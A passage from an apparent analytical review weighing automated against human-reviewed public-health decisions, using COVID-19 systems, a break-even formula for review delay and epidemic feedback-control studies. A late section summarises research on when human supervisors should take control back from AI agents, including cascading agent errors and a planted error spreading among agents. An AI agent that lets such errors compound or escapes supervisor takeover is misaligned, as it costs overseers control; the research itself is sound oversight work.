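The model's diagnoses were about as accurate as the students' overall (83% and 84%), but on pneumonia it was correct in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for the students. It often diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, even though it had identified the patient's pneumonia. The error did little harm to the virtual patient, who needed antibiotics, oxygen and fluids anyway. It would matter more in outbreak detection, because a health department that watched for a rise in pneumonia diagnoses would miss nearly half of these cases.

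The model also covered only 22% of the recommended conversation with patients, while the students covered 62%. In a real outbreak, the skipped questions might include where the patient had travelled.

### What a person adds to the time and the result

Neither of these studies included a person working with the system. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* timed all three arrangements, although its subject is far from pandemic policy. Physicians alone took an average of 479 seconds per case, physicians with AI took 163, and AI alone took 86. Adding AI saved 317 seconds, about four-fifths of the total saving, and removing the physician saved another 77. Experts also scored the quality of the decisions, but those scores don't measure how often the decisions were wrong.

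A hybrid response isn't always faster than people alone. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small randomized trial in which some teams of students could consult a language model while treating simulated injuries. These teams were no faster or more accurate than the others, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Observers noticed they often stopped to read the model's output and talked to one another less. The law students in the debt-case experiment became faster and more accurate, perhaps because their system pointed them to the relevant passage, while the medical students had to work out what to ask.

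The order of work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu's team, which found that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. An official who receives a finished plan to sign is working in sequence with the AI.

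The table lists the main comparisons. An empty cell means that the study gives no measurement of that kind.

| Arrangement | Task | Latency | Error | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Choosing a pandemic measure | | | No study found |
| Person reviews every alert | Containing computer attacks | Median 28.7 minutes | 41 of 73 attacks not contained | Simulation with assumed review times |
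| Automatic, with unsure cases sent to a person | Containing computer attacks | Median 8.9 minutes | 56 of 73 attacks not contained; 2 of 16 daily actions wrongful | Simulation |
| People alone | Labelling disaster posts and images | | 37% not correct | Measured, 61 volunteers, victims and stakeholders |
| Automatic | Labelling disaster posts and images | | 12% wrong | Measured on existing data |
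| Students alone | Treating virtual emergency patients | 484 seconds | 10.7% not completed; 16% of diagnoses wrong | Measured in a training program |
| Automatic | Treating virtual emergency patients | 303 seconds | 5.0% not completed; 17% of diagnoses wrong | Measured in a training program |
| Physician alone | Traditional Chinese medicine | 479 seconds | | Measured |
| Physician with AI | Traditional Chinese medicine | 163 seconds | | Measured |
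| Automatic | Traditional Chinese medicine | 86 seconds | | Measured |
| Experts alone | Finding outbreaks in 840 graphs | 15 hours | | Estimated from measured speed |
| Automatic | Finding outbreaks in 840 graphs | 3 to 25 minutes | | Measured |
| Automatic | Tracing infections in a hospital | | Missed 24% of the links staff found | Measured against staff findings |

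## Decisions made automatically during the COVID-19 pandemic

Between 2020 and 2022, governments and at least one hospital used software to decide who should stay at home, who should take a test and who should get a vaccine first. Five systems left enough of a record to examine: a contact-tracing app in England and Wales, phone tracking in Israel, a vaccine list at Stanford Medicine in California, border testing in Greece, and health codes in China's Henan province.

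Nobody ran a version with human review alongside these automatic systems, so these cases can't show how many errors a reviewer would have caught. They are also a biased sample, because people write about systems that do unusually well or cause a scandal. But the systems' mistakes affected real people, and there is some record of how those people complained and how officials responded.

### Exposure alerts in England and Wales

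The NHS COVID-19 app, launched on 24 September 2020, used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones were nearby. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app calculated a risk score for each recent contact and alerted everyone above a threshold. The BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record* describes the threshold as roughly 15 minutes within two metres. The alert advised people to isolate for up to 10 days, but the law did not require them to.

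Alerts usually arrived within four hours, and no official reviewed them first. An official would have had little to check, because the data were anonymous and the app did not track where users went. People did review the rule for sending alerts. They lowered its threshold in October 2020, which produced 2.9 times as many alerts per positive user, and lowered it again in December.

Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, counted about 7.0 million alerts in the first year, triggered by 2.1 million positive results. They estimated that the alerts averted about 1 million cases (with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). There was no comparison group without the app, so they calculated the cases averted each day by multiplying five quantities:

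1. the number of alerts
2. the share of recipients who were infected
3. the share of the infectious period that remained before the recipient found out in some other way
4. the reduction in risky contacts after an alert
5. the number of later infections that each recipient would have started.

The fourth quantity is one of the weakest, because there was little data on what people did after an alert. Kendall and colleagues assumed that recipients cut their risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021 and by 40% after that, and varied these two figures to produce the ranges. The October 2020 change gives the estimate some independent support, because an earlier study found that when alerts per positive user rose 2.9 times, the app's estimated effect rose 2.4 to 2.8 times.

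If the central estimates are right, the app prevented one case for every 7 alerts and one death for every 730. Those 730 alerts could have kept people at home for up to 7,300 days in total, although many people isolated for less time or not at all.

Most people who received an alert were probably not infected. In late 2020, between 5% and 7% of recipients later reported a positive test, though others must have been infected without taking a test or reporting it. Alerting the rest wasn't necessarily a policy error, because the only evidence available at the time was that they had been close to an infected person. Recipients were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive, and 26 times as likely in May 2021.

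The app's main advantage over human contact tracers was that it could handle any number of cases. When cases surged, the tracers reached fewer contacts per case. In the week to 21 July 2021, they failed to reach 14% of the infected people on their list.

The app sent a record 689,313 alerts that week, up from 520,194 in the first week of the month, according to PublicTechnology's *Covid app contact alerts neared 700,000 last week*. Journalists called the surge the "pingdemic". Car makers and pubs ran short of staff, and some bar workers told the BBC that their managers had told them to delete the app.

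The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) concluded that the pingdemic directly affected the economy, and that around 4.5 million people were isolating in a single week, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. If that week was in mid-July, most of them would have been isolating for reasons other than an app alert, such as a positive test or a call from a tracer, because the app sent only about 1.3 million alerts in the two weeks to 21 July.

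Alerts rose because infections had risen, not because the software had broken down. But each alert now prevented fewer deaths, because vaccination had made the disease less deadly. Kendall and colleagues put the death rate among known cases at 1.9% in the winter wave and 0.2% in the summer one, so preventing a case in July saved about a tenth as many lives. A day at home still cost a bar worker as much as before. The app's rule did not adjust for this change, and the app gave the same advice until people changed the rule.

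On 2 August the UK government changed the app to look for contacts in the previous two days, instead of five, when a user without symptoms tested positive. In *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, the government said that the risk threshold would stay the same and predicted that just as many high-risk contacts would get an alert. It had already let some key workers take daily tests instead of isolating. From 16 August it advised fully vaccinated contacts in England to take a test but did not ask them to isolate.

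### Quarantine by phone location in Israel

Israel's system used similar criteria for contact, but its messages were orders. In March 2020 the government authorised the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, to use its phone-tracking technology to find people who had been near a COVID-19 patient. The health ministry could not trace enough contacts itself. The Shin Bet's leaders were reluctant to take on the job, according to Israel Hayom (2021).

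According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ministry sent the agency a patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The agency traced the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and returned the details of the patient's close contacts. The ministry then ordered each of them by text message to quarantine at home.

The most reliable figures come from an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August 2020, the security service had examined the contacts of 43,250 patients and identified 499,577 contacts. The audit describes these contacts as required to quarantine but does not give the number of quarantine orders, which was probably lower because some people appeared more than once.

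Of the contacts identified by phone tracking, 17,719 later tested positive, or about 3.5%. Among contacts that health workers identified by interviewing patients, about 24% tested positive. Phone tracking therefore sent about 28 people into quarantine for each infected person it found, compared with about 4 for interviews.

That comparison is a little unfair to phone tracking, because patients in interviews name the people they live and socialise with, who are at high risk, whereas tracking can also identify a stranger on a bus. The agency estimated that it had located 40% to 60% of the patients who were not relatives of another patient. Other calculations also give phone tracking a higher yield. Ynet News' *Shin Bet coronavirus tracking* reported about 7% for the period to 29 April, and the health ministry later calculated 7.3% for the second round of tracking, which began in July, after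 adjusting for family members and duplicates. Both figures are still far below 24%.

Some of the people in quarantine had not been near a patient. Privacy International's *Israel* explains that phone location isn't precise enough to distinguish two people in the same room from two people on either side of a door, such as a customer and someone delivering food. Clerks also entered wrong phone numbers, and in one case the agency tracked a healthy person with the same name as a patient, according to Israel Hayom (2020). A health ministry representative told a parliamentary committee that phone tracking had wrongly sent more than 12,000 people into quarantine, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*.

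According to the audit, the agency ran random quality checks, so a person presumably looked at some of the matches. For most people, though, the first chance of human review came after the quarantine order, and in the early weeks they had no right of appeal, according to Privacy International. Shindman reported in *Israel’s corona tracking in chaos as healthy people ordered into quarantine* that when tracking resumed in July after a three-week break, so many people called the ministry to ask how they had been exposed that its phone system crashed.

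The ministry later ran a hotline for appeals, which took 22,554 calls in one week in August 2020. The ministry released more than half of the callers from quarantine. If each person called once, that is over 11,000 people in a week, close to the 12,000 mistakes that the ministry's representative acknowledged. The two figures may cover different periods, and some callers may have been in quarantine because of an interview. The published summary of the audit does not give the total number of appeals or the share that succeeded.

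More than half of the callers succeeded, but that rate may overstate the share of all orders that were wrong, because people who had been home alone on the day of the supposed contact had a strong reason to call, while those who remembered the contact did not. Israel still had to do much of the work of human review, only later and by phone. The hotline took about 3,200 calls a day that week, while the agency had found about 4,200 contacts a day on average when tracking was running.

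### Stanford Medicine's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which of its thousands of employees would get its first 5,000 doses of the Pfizer vaccine. The formula gave each employee a score, and Stanford vaccinated in order of the scores. According to PBS (2020), the formula took into account age, job and public health guidance.

The list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who did much of the work with COVID-19 patients. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients had taken their place, and quoted a resident who said residents were the ones asked to put patients on breathing tubes. The points for age probably contributed, since most residents are young. Government Technology quotes a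 critic's example of a 68-year-old radiologist ranked ahead of 29-year-olds who worked in the emergency department every day.

Hospital officials could have checked the list before using it, which would have made this a hybrid response, but it is not clear that anyone did. SorryWatch, a blog about public apologies, reads Stanford's apology as an admission that nobody noticed the flaws at first and that officials then dismissed them. Angela Primbas, a resident, told the student newspaper that residents, senior doctors, programme directors and heads of department had no part in the decision. If so, the people most likely to notice the mistake did not see the list in time.

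The list's error was an omission, like the essential actions missing from the Shanghai system's plans. Anyone who thought to count the residents on the list would have found the problem in minutes.

The residents got the list changed by protesting. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the chief residents sent the leadership an angry letter on a Thursday night, that residents protested the next morning, and that Stanford apologised the same day. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that the hospital then dropped the formula and gave residents more doses. Few people affected by an automatic decision can protest in person to whoever is responsible, and even fewer do work that the institution depends on.

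At the protest, the director of the ambulatory care team told the crowd that the algorithm "clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire, 2020). Karen Hao, who reported on the case for *MIT Technology Review*, told Marketplace that the algorithm was not very complex. It followed the rules its designers had written, so the mistake was theirs, and blaming the algorithm made it less clear who should have caught it.

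### Border tests in Greece

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 without enough tests for everyone who arrived. It used a reinforcement-learning system called Eva to choose whom to test, based on each traveller's country, region, age and sex and on recent test results at the border. Unlike the simulated policymakers described earlier, Eva learned from a real epidemic.

According to *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, Eva's two goals were to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible and to estimate reliably how common the virus was. Both goals had to share the same supply of tests. Testing only the groups with the most infections so far would have missed outbreaks in new places, so Eva also tested travellers from groups about which it had little data.

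Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Greece tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 households a day. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reported that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. To find as many by random testing, Greece would have needed to test about 31% of households. Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that selected travellers by epidemiological statistics, probably in part because border test results were newer than official case counts.

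These multiples compare Eva with estimates of what other methods would have found, not with a second group of travellers chosen at random. They also measure infections found, so they don't show how many cases or deaths Eva prevented in Greece. More than four in five households entered without a test, and some must have brought the virus.

The government helped to design and deploy Eva, and the main paper on the system, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, has five Greek medical researchers among its authors. Officials decided to open Greece's borders and test only some arrivals. Eva then selected the travellers, apparently without an official approving each choice. A bad choice did little harm to the traveller, who took an unnecessary test, but it used up a test that might have found an infection. Each result went back into the system, so Eva could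 correct its estimates without anyone having to complain.

### Red codes in Henan

China's health codes were colours in a phone app that determined whether a person could travel or enter public places. A red code was supposed to mean that the person had the virus or was a close contact of someone who did. In June 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan found that their codes had turned red, though they had no connection to an outbreak. The banks had blocked withdrawals since April, and many of these customers were planning to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital.

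Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports the findings of the city's disciplinary authorities. Two senior epidemic control officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, decided without authorization to give depositors red codes, and three others, including one from the city's data bureau, carried out the decision. The decision affected 1,317 people, of whom 446 were in Zhengzhou. The others were outside Henan and had scanned Zhengzhou location codes that other people had shared with them, according to SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*.

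Under the definitions used here, this was a human decision and a false action, which software helped enforce. Without the app, officials would have had to persuade hundreds of guards and ticket inspectors to turn away people who were not ill, and some might have asked why. Instead, staff at each checkpoint saw a red screen and had no reason to doubt it. Requiring human approval for every red code would not have helped if the approvers were the people who wanted to stop the protest.

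All Israel News reported that Israeli police arrested a health ministry contractor on suspicion of sending his former girlfriend official messages that falsely ordered her into quarantine. Suspicion arose only after she appealed repeatedly.

### Fixed rules and their mistakes

Four of the five systems used simple rules: a threshold for the risk of a contact, a match between phone locations, a points formula, and a colour code that officials could override. Eva learned from its results, but it could only choose whom to test. None of the five resembled the language-model agents of 2026, which can propose measures for a whole city, and none decided whether to close schools or impose a lockdown. Their error rates therefore do not indicate how often a current AI system would choose the wrong measure.

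Stanford's formula was a fixed rule, so it passed over nearly all the residents at once, which made the error easy to notice and trace to the formula. A language model can give different answers to the same question, as the varying estimates of hospital demand in Italy showed. If such a model had ranked Stanford's staff, it might have left out a third of the residents in no obvious pattern, and they might never have realised that they shared a complaint. However, it might also have correctly placed doctors who treat COVID-19 patients near the front, which the formula failed to do.

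Other mistakes did not depend on how sophisticated the software was. A wrong phone number in the health ministry's records would cause errors in a better system too, unless the system could check the number against another source. A better model would not have stopped the officials in Zhengzhou either, if they could still change its output.

### Appeals and corrections

The five systems differed most in what happened to someone on the wrong end of a decision.

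| System | What officials could undo | How people could contest it | Cost of a false action |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS app | The advice, but not the days at home | They could ignore it | Up to 10 days at home, sometimes without pay |
| Phone tracking in Israel | The order, but not the days in quarantine | No appeal at first, later a hotline | Up to 14 days of compulsory quarantine |
| Stanford's vaccine list | The list, but not a dose already given | A letter and a protest | A dose for someone at low risk while an exposed doctor waits |
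| Eva | Very little needed undoing | Little need to | One wasted test |
| Henan's health codes | The colour, but not the days of restriction | Complaints online and to journalists | No access to transport or public places, and a missed protest |

A false alert from the NHS app and a false order in Israel could keep someone at home for a similar length of time. But someone in England who knew the alert was wrong, perhaps because the contact had been through a wall, could go to work the next day, while an Israeli in the same position had to get through to the hotline first. The drawback of letting people ignore alerts was that infected people could ignore them too.

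Releasing one person from quarantine does not correct the fault that put them there. If the tracking placed everyone in a block of flats in the same room as a patient, only the neighbours who called the hotline were released. Israel's State Comptroller recommended that the Shin Bet use appeals to find faults in its location tools. Britain instead changed its app's settings for everyone, so people did not have to appeal individually.

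How quickly officials corrected a mistake seems to have depended more on who was affected than on how much harm it did. Stanford's doctors got an apology within a day of their letter. In Zhengzhou, the codes of a depositor and four members of her family turned red on 14 June and green again the same day, after heavy media coverage. Another depositor, in Qingdao, received her first red code on 11 June, and a week later her local code also turned red, although she hadn't left the city.

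The authorities removed Feng from his post and demoted Zhang. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were internal Party punishments and that legal responsibility was still undecided. The authorities did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. In July, after the punishments, Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red.

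## When the time saved outweighs the errors added

The records of the automatic systems of 2020 to 2022 can't show how long a review is worth waiting for. The examples below use a short formula to calculate this break-even delay from assumed error rates.

### The break-even delay

Count the harm that follows a right decision, taken at once, as 1, and the harm that follows a wrong one as w. If a system gets a share a of its decisions wrong and acts without review, the average harm is (1 − a) + aw, which is the same as 1 + a(w − 1). With review, the share of wrong decisions falls to h, but the measure takes effect D days later. By then infections have grown by a factor of exp(rD), where r is the daily growth rate, 0.693 divided by the doubling time. If all the harm grows in step with infections, the average harm with review is exp(rD) × (1 + h(w − 1)). Review is therefore worth its delay when

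exp(rD) < (1 + a(w − 1)) / (1 + h(w − 1))

Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces that to 4%, and a wrong decision does five times as much harm as a right one. The right-hand side is then 1.4 / 1.16, or about 1.21, so review reduces harm as long as infections grow by less than 21% while it takes place. That growth takes about 20 hours if infections double every three days, and 3.8 days if they double every 14 days. The poor reviewer described earlier, who leaves 9.8% of decisions wrong, would have to finish within about 36 minutes to reduce harm in the faster epidemic.

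D counts only the delay to the measure, so a review that fits into an existing wait costs nothing.

The table keeps the error rates at 10% and 4% and changes only w.

| Harm of a wrong decision (w) | Break-even delay, doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 hours | 1.1 days |
| 5 | 20 hours | 3.8 days |
| 10 | 35 hours | 6.8 days |
| 50 | 3 days | 14 days |

With these error rates, the break-even delay never exceeds 1.3 doubling times, or about 4 days in the fast epidemic, however large w becomes. The limit exists because, in the formula, the harm from a wrong decision also grows during the wait.

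A health department can also use the formula to work out how good a reviewer has to be. With a three-day doubling time and w = 5, an hour's review is worthwhile if it removes at least about one in 30 of the system's errors, after subtracting any it adds. A six-hour review must remove a fifth of them, and a full day's review almost three-quarters. If review takes more than 35 hours, the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of even a perfect reviewer.

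Early in an outbreak, officials may badly misjudge the doubling time. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every 3 days on average before strong measures began, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. Most early publications had given 5 to 7 days. In the example with w = 5, the European range gives a break-even delay of 14 to 28 hours, while a doubling time of 7 days gives 46 hours. An official who relied on the early estimates could have allowed a review to run more than twice as long as the true break-even delay.

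### When there may be no outbreak

Failing to act does more harm the longer an epidemic grows. But closing schools over a cluster of ordinary coughs does the same harm tomorrow as today, and waiting for review does no harm because there is no epidemic. The formula does not account for this difference, so it underestimates the value of review when many alarms are false.

In the earlier example of 1,000 signals, 5 were real emergencies, and the system took about 5 correct actions and 20 false ones. Suppose a reviewer stops 65% of the false actions, and each needless measure does a tenth as much harm as a real outbreak that gets a prompt response. The reviewer then prevents 13 needless measures, which together would do as much harm as about 1.3 such outbreaks. But each real outbreak grows during the review. The harm from the delay equals the harm prevented once infections have grown by 27%,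 which takes about 25 hours if they double every three days.

If 50 of the signals are real, the same reviewer stops almost as many false actions but delays ten times as many correct ones, so the break-even delay falls to less than three hours. A review that makes sense in a quiet year may therefore be far too slow during a pandemic. These figures leave out the real alarms that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and counting them would shorten both break-even delays.

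The closest published analysis of this trade-off, *Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018), simulated a livestock disease spreading among 1,000 farms. The government could vaccinate only once and had to choose the day and the number of farms. Vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it to the disease. The average cost was lowest when the government waited 40 days, even though infections at first doubled about every 14 days.

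Waiting was worthwhile because some outbreaks died out by themselves, and in the others the government learned how fast the disease was spreading and could choose the number of farms better. The best time to act was day 28 when Thompson and colleagues looked only at outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days, and day 30 when they assumed that the government knew the reproduction number from the start.

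They also wrote a program that compares the expected cost of acting now with that of acting on each later date, and recommends acting once no later date has a lower expected cost. On average, it did better than acting after a fixed number of days or infected farms. An automated response therefore does not have to be immediate, since software can also work out when to wait.

A 40-day wait would be indefensible for most dangerous human diseases, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem of withholding treatment from people. Vaccination was also unusually expensive in their model. The government benefited from data that arrived during the wait, which a reviewer who spends a day rereading the original report would not have.

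### Mistakes that last and mistakes that spread

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on whether officials can undo it. Thompson and colleagues describe "real options", an approach from investment theory that places a value on keeping a choice open when the future is uncertain and a measure has costs that nobody can recover. They suggest that if control is irreversible, it may be better to start small and do more once the evidence is stronger.

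Irreversibility can also be a reason to act quickly. Deaths from a late lockdown can't be undone, and a government that waits in order to keep its options open will soon have fewer options if infections are doubling every three days.

The formula also treats decisions one at a time, so it doesn't account for what happens when many places use the same system. Suppose 50 regions each decide whether to restrict gatherings, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If separate teams decide independently, about five regions will be wrong. If all 50 use one system on the same evidence, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be wrong.

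The average number of errors is five in both cases, but the consequences differ. If only five regions fail to act, their neighbours can lend them hospital beds, and officials can see that infections are falling elsewhere. Neither is possible if all 50 fail to act. The contrast is smaller in practice because health departments read the same guidance and copy one another, so they are not fully independent.

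### Compliance after a false alarm

A needless measure may also make people less willing to follow the next one. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a paper on whether people tire of following rules, describes "evacuation fatigue" in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides, where people have died because they ignored a warning after several false alarms. The literature review in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* links frequent false alarms to warning fatigue and a loss of government credibility.

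The evidence for pandemics is thinner. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* argues that people who have to isolate while few others are infected may ignore the same request in a later wave. The paper presents this as a risk rather than a measured effect, and recommends telling people that they may be isolating without being infected. In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, people in the UK gave "alert fatigue" as a main reason for breaking rules, and some said the rules changed too often to keep up with. A system that changed the rules every few days might therefore reduce compliance, even if each change were correct.

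*No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* found no significant link between repeating a message about COVID-19 and compliance. But it tested only one health recommendation and measured what people intended to do. Repeated messages also differ from false alarms, because people can hear good advice many times without ever finding it wrong.

A small loss of compliance could make a lockdown much slower to reduce infections. Suppose a lockdown normally reduces the reproduction number from 1.5 to 0.75, and each infection leads to the next after five days. Infections then halve every 12 days. If earlier false alarms reduce compliance enough to make the lockdown a fifth less effective, the reproduction number falls only to 0.9, and infections take 33 days to halve. Part of the harm from a needless lockdown would then occur during the next epidemic, and would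 probably not be attributed to that lockdown.

### Reacting to old figures

Confirmed cases show the effect of a measure sooner than counts of intensive care beds do. Even so, Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically had no visible effect on confirmed cases for at least nine days, during which cases could grow eightfold. After the UK told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days.

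Suppose a system adds a restriction each day that reported cases rise, and its first restriction is strong enough to end the growth. Reported cases keep rising for nine days, so the system adds nine more. A committee that meets weekly would add one or two. The committee does better here only because it meets less often, and it would do worse if the first restriction were too weak.

Late reports also cause errors when an epidemic is shrinking. *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025) explains that reports of older infections can then push the day's count above the true number of new ones and make the reproduction number look too high. As a result, the system may keep restrictions it no longer needs. For the latest days, many infections are not yet in the data and estimates become very unstable. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of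 Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) presents a method that steadies them by pulling the most recent values towards a constant level, but this presumably makes a real change harder to see at first.

Rypdal (2021), in *The tipping effect of delayed interventions on the evolution of COVID-19 incidence*, worked out what happens when a government reacts to old figures again and again. In this model, restrictions tighten while infections are above a threshold and loosen while they are below it, and they change faster the further infections are from the threshold:

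d(ln R)/dt = −k [X(t − delay) − X*]

Here X is the number of new infections a day, X* is the threshold, and k is how strongly the government reacts. Each wave is smaller than the one before if the delay between infection and response is short, and larger if the delay is more than about eight days. Rypdal notes that governments were responding to figures one to two weeks old, so many of them may already have been past that limit.

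The exact number should not be trusted much, as Rypdal says, because the model reduces all of politics to one equation. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) proves a similar result for a different model, in which the waves grow once the delay exceeds about 1.6 times the average infectious period. If that period is eight days, as Rypdal assumes, the limit would be almost 13 days.

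Review adds to this delay. If the figures are seven days old, a day spent on approval brings the total delay to eight days, which is where Rypdal's waves start to grow. Removing the reviewer would help in that case, but testing people a few days earlier would help more. A system could also avoid much of the overreaction by accounting for its own recent measures before adding another.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, concluded that strategies that let the virus spread at a controlled rate can fail because of delay, fast growth and uncertainty, but that strategies that suppress it can work if they are strong enough and start early. A government that suppresses the virus does not need to adjust its measures as finely, so it depends less on the latest figures.

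### Fixed plans and frequent correction

If old figures are misleading, a government might prefer a plan that relies less on them. *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching* (2020) proposes alternating a set number of working days with a set number of lockdown days, and changing those numbers only slowly as averaged data come in. In its simulations, switching lockdowns on and off according to two-week-old data could lead to repeated waves of infection.

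A fixed plan has to be right about the disease from the start. Its lockdowns will be too short if the virus spreads more easily than the planners thought, and longer than necessary if it spreads less easily. A feedback policy changes as results come in, so it can correct for a wrong estimate.

*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) compares a feedback program with a fixed plan in simulations of diseases like COVID-19 and Ebola. The feedback program chooses between no restrictions, social distancing (which halves transmission) and lockdown (which cuts it by 80%). At each policy review, it estimates the reproduction number from recent cases, simulates each option about two weeks ahead, and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for infections and restrictions. The fixed plan for COVID-19 alternates 45 days of lockdown with 9 days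 without restrictions.

The feedback program generally controlled the epidemic at a lower cost than the fixed plan. It also kept the epidemic under control when a new variant raised the basic reproduction number from 3.5 to 4.5, and when measures worked better or worse than expected. Beregi and Parag argue that the fixed plan could fail under such changes because it depends on accurate knowledge of the disease.

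The fixed plan could limit the peak better when reports took 10.5 to 14 days or more to arrive, particularly if nearly all of them were equally late. Such delays are plausible, since Beregi and Parag cite estimates of 9 to 12 days for COVID-19 in Italy.

They also tested how often the program should be allowed to change its decision. Reports arrived after 10.5 days on average, and only about 30% of infections were ever reported. For the disease like COVID-19, infections overshot the target about 5 times with weekly reviews and 10 times with fortnightly ones. For the slower disease like Ebola, the overshoot was about 3 times with weekly reviews and 4 times with fortnightly ones. The program imposed restrictions for similar shares of the time under both schedules, so the difference came from the timing of the measures rather than their strictness.

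These results support frequent correction, which software can provide without tiring. Frequent correction does not require removing the reviewer, because officials can also meet weekly. The program also had advantages that a real one would lack. It had access to the average effect of each measure, and the simulated public never lost patience. Beregi and Parag warn that changing intrusive measures more often could itself reduce compliance.

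van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, show that the program can be much simpler. Their controller sets restrictions from two numbers: how far hospital cases are from a target now, and how far they have been from it in total over time. It kept a simulated epidemic under control with basic reproduction numbers from 1.04 to 5.18 and hospital delays from 4 to 28 days, although the simulation assumed that the strictest measures could always stop the virus. Faster data reduced both infections and restrictions. But van Heusden and colleagues also warn that swinging too quickly between light and severe measures can cause wild oscillations in cases.

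### When a person should take back control

The break-even formula assumes a constant error rate, but one mistake can lead to another. If a system wrongly concludes that closing schools has failed, it may close workplaces too, and then misjudge the effect of both.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically for AI agents in general. An incident can be a false belief, such as a wrong account of the situation, or an impossible action, such as using a tool that isn't there. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents, though this effect fades with time. A supervisor can leave the AI in charge, or take over and choose how much effort to spend on checking. Checking makes incidents less likely to trigger others, but a person costs more than the AI, and every handover has a cost.

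Yan and colleagues then trained a program to make these choices in simulations. When the AI was in charge at the start, a person was in control for 0.9% of the time if incidents only weakly triggered others, 46.4% if they did so at the model's standard strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much. Raising it from 75% to 125% of its standard level reduced the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

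Switching between automated and human control did better overall than using either throughout. The simulated supervisor tended to take over after a cluster of incidents and hand control back after a quiet period. The break-even formula gives a similar result. If a recent mistake doubles the system's error rate from 10% to 20%, and review still removes 60% of errors, the break-even delay in the fast epidemic rises from about 20 hours to 32.

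The evidence that incidents cluster comes from software agents, not epidemics. In records of coding agents and other multi-step tasks, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones. The coding test covered only 52 incidents, and Yan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. The model includes the assumption that checking breaks the chain of incidents.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, which a health department could not count on. Yan and colleagues leave detection delays to future work, but say that such delays could let incidents build up and make sustained supervision more valuable. The effect of having several agents pass work to one another is also unclear. Yan and colleagues cite one study in which a single planted error led to widespread failure and a false consensus, and another in which made-up claims faded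 as they passed from agent to agent.

### Where automatic action is most convincing

Suppose infections double every three days, and a laboratory confirms a case at 6 p.m. on a Friday. An automatic system can message the patient's contacts within minutes and ask them to take a test. If the message has to wait for an official who starts work at 8 a.m. on Monday, infections will have grown by about 80% by then. Someone who gets a message by mistake takes an unnecessary test and perhaps worries for an evening.

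For a measure this mild, w might be only 1.2. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, it is worth waiting up to about 74 minutes for the good reviewer, who leaves 4% of decisions wrong. It is worth waiting only about two and a half minutes for the poor reviewer, which leaves little time for a review.

The case for removing human review is stronger when there are many decisions to check. If each check took five minutes, reviewing the alerts that the NHS app sent in its busiest week would have required more than 1,400 people working full time. They would have caught few errors because the data was anonymous.

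The argument is much weaker for a compulsory measure such as quarantine, where w is higher and a longer review can be worthwhile. It also does not cover a decision to do nothing. If the system dismisses the Friday result as a laboratory error and messages nobody, the harm can be far greater than that of an unnecessary test.

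## Ways to act quickly and still have decisions reviewed

In the Friday-evening example, the message waits 62 hours, almost entirely because the official is not at work. A health department can shorten the wait and still have a person check the decision. Officials can review a measure before the outbreak, review it after a temporary version has started, review only some decisions, or have someone on duty at all hours.

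### Measures authorised in advance

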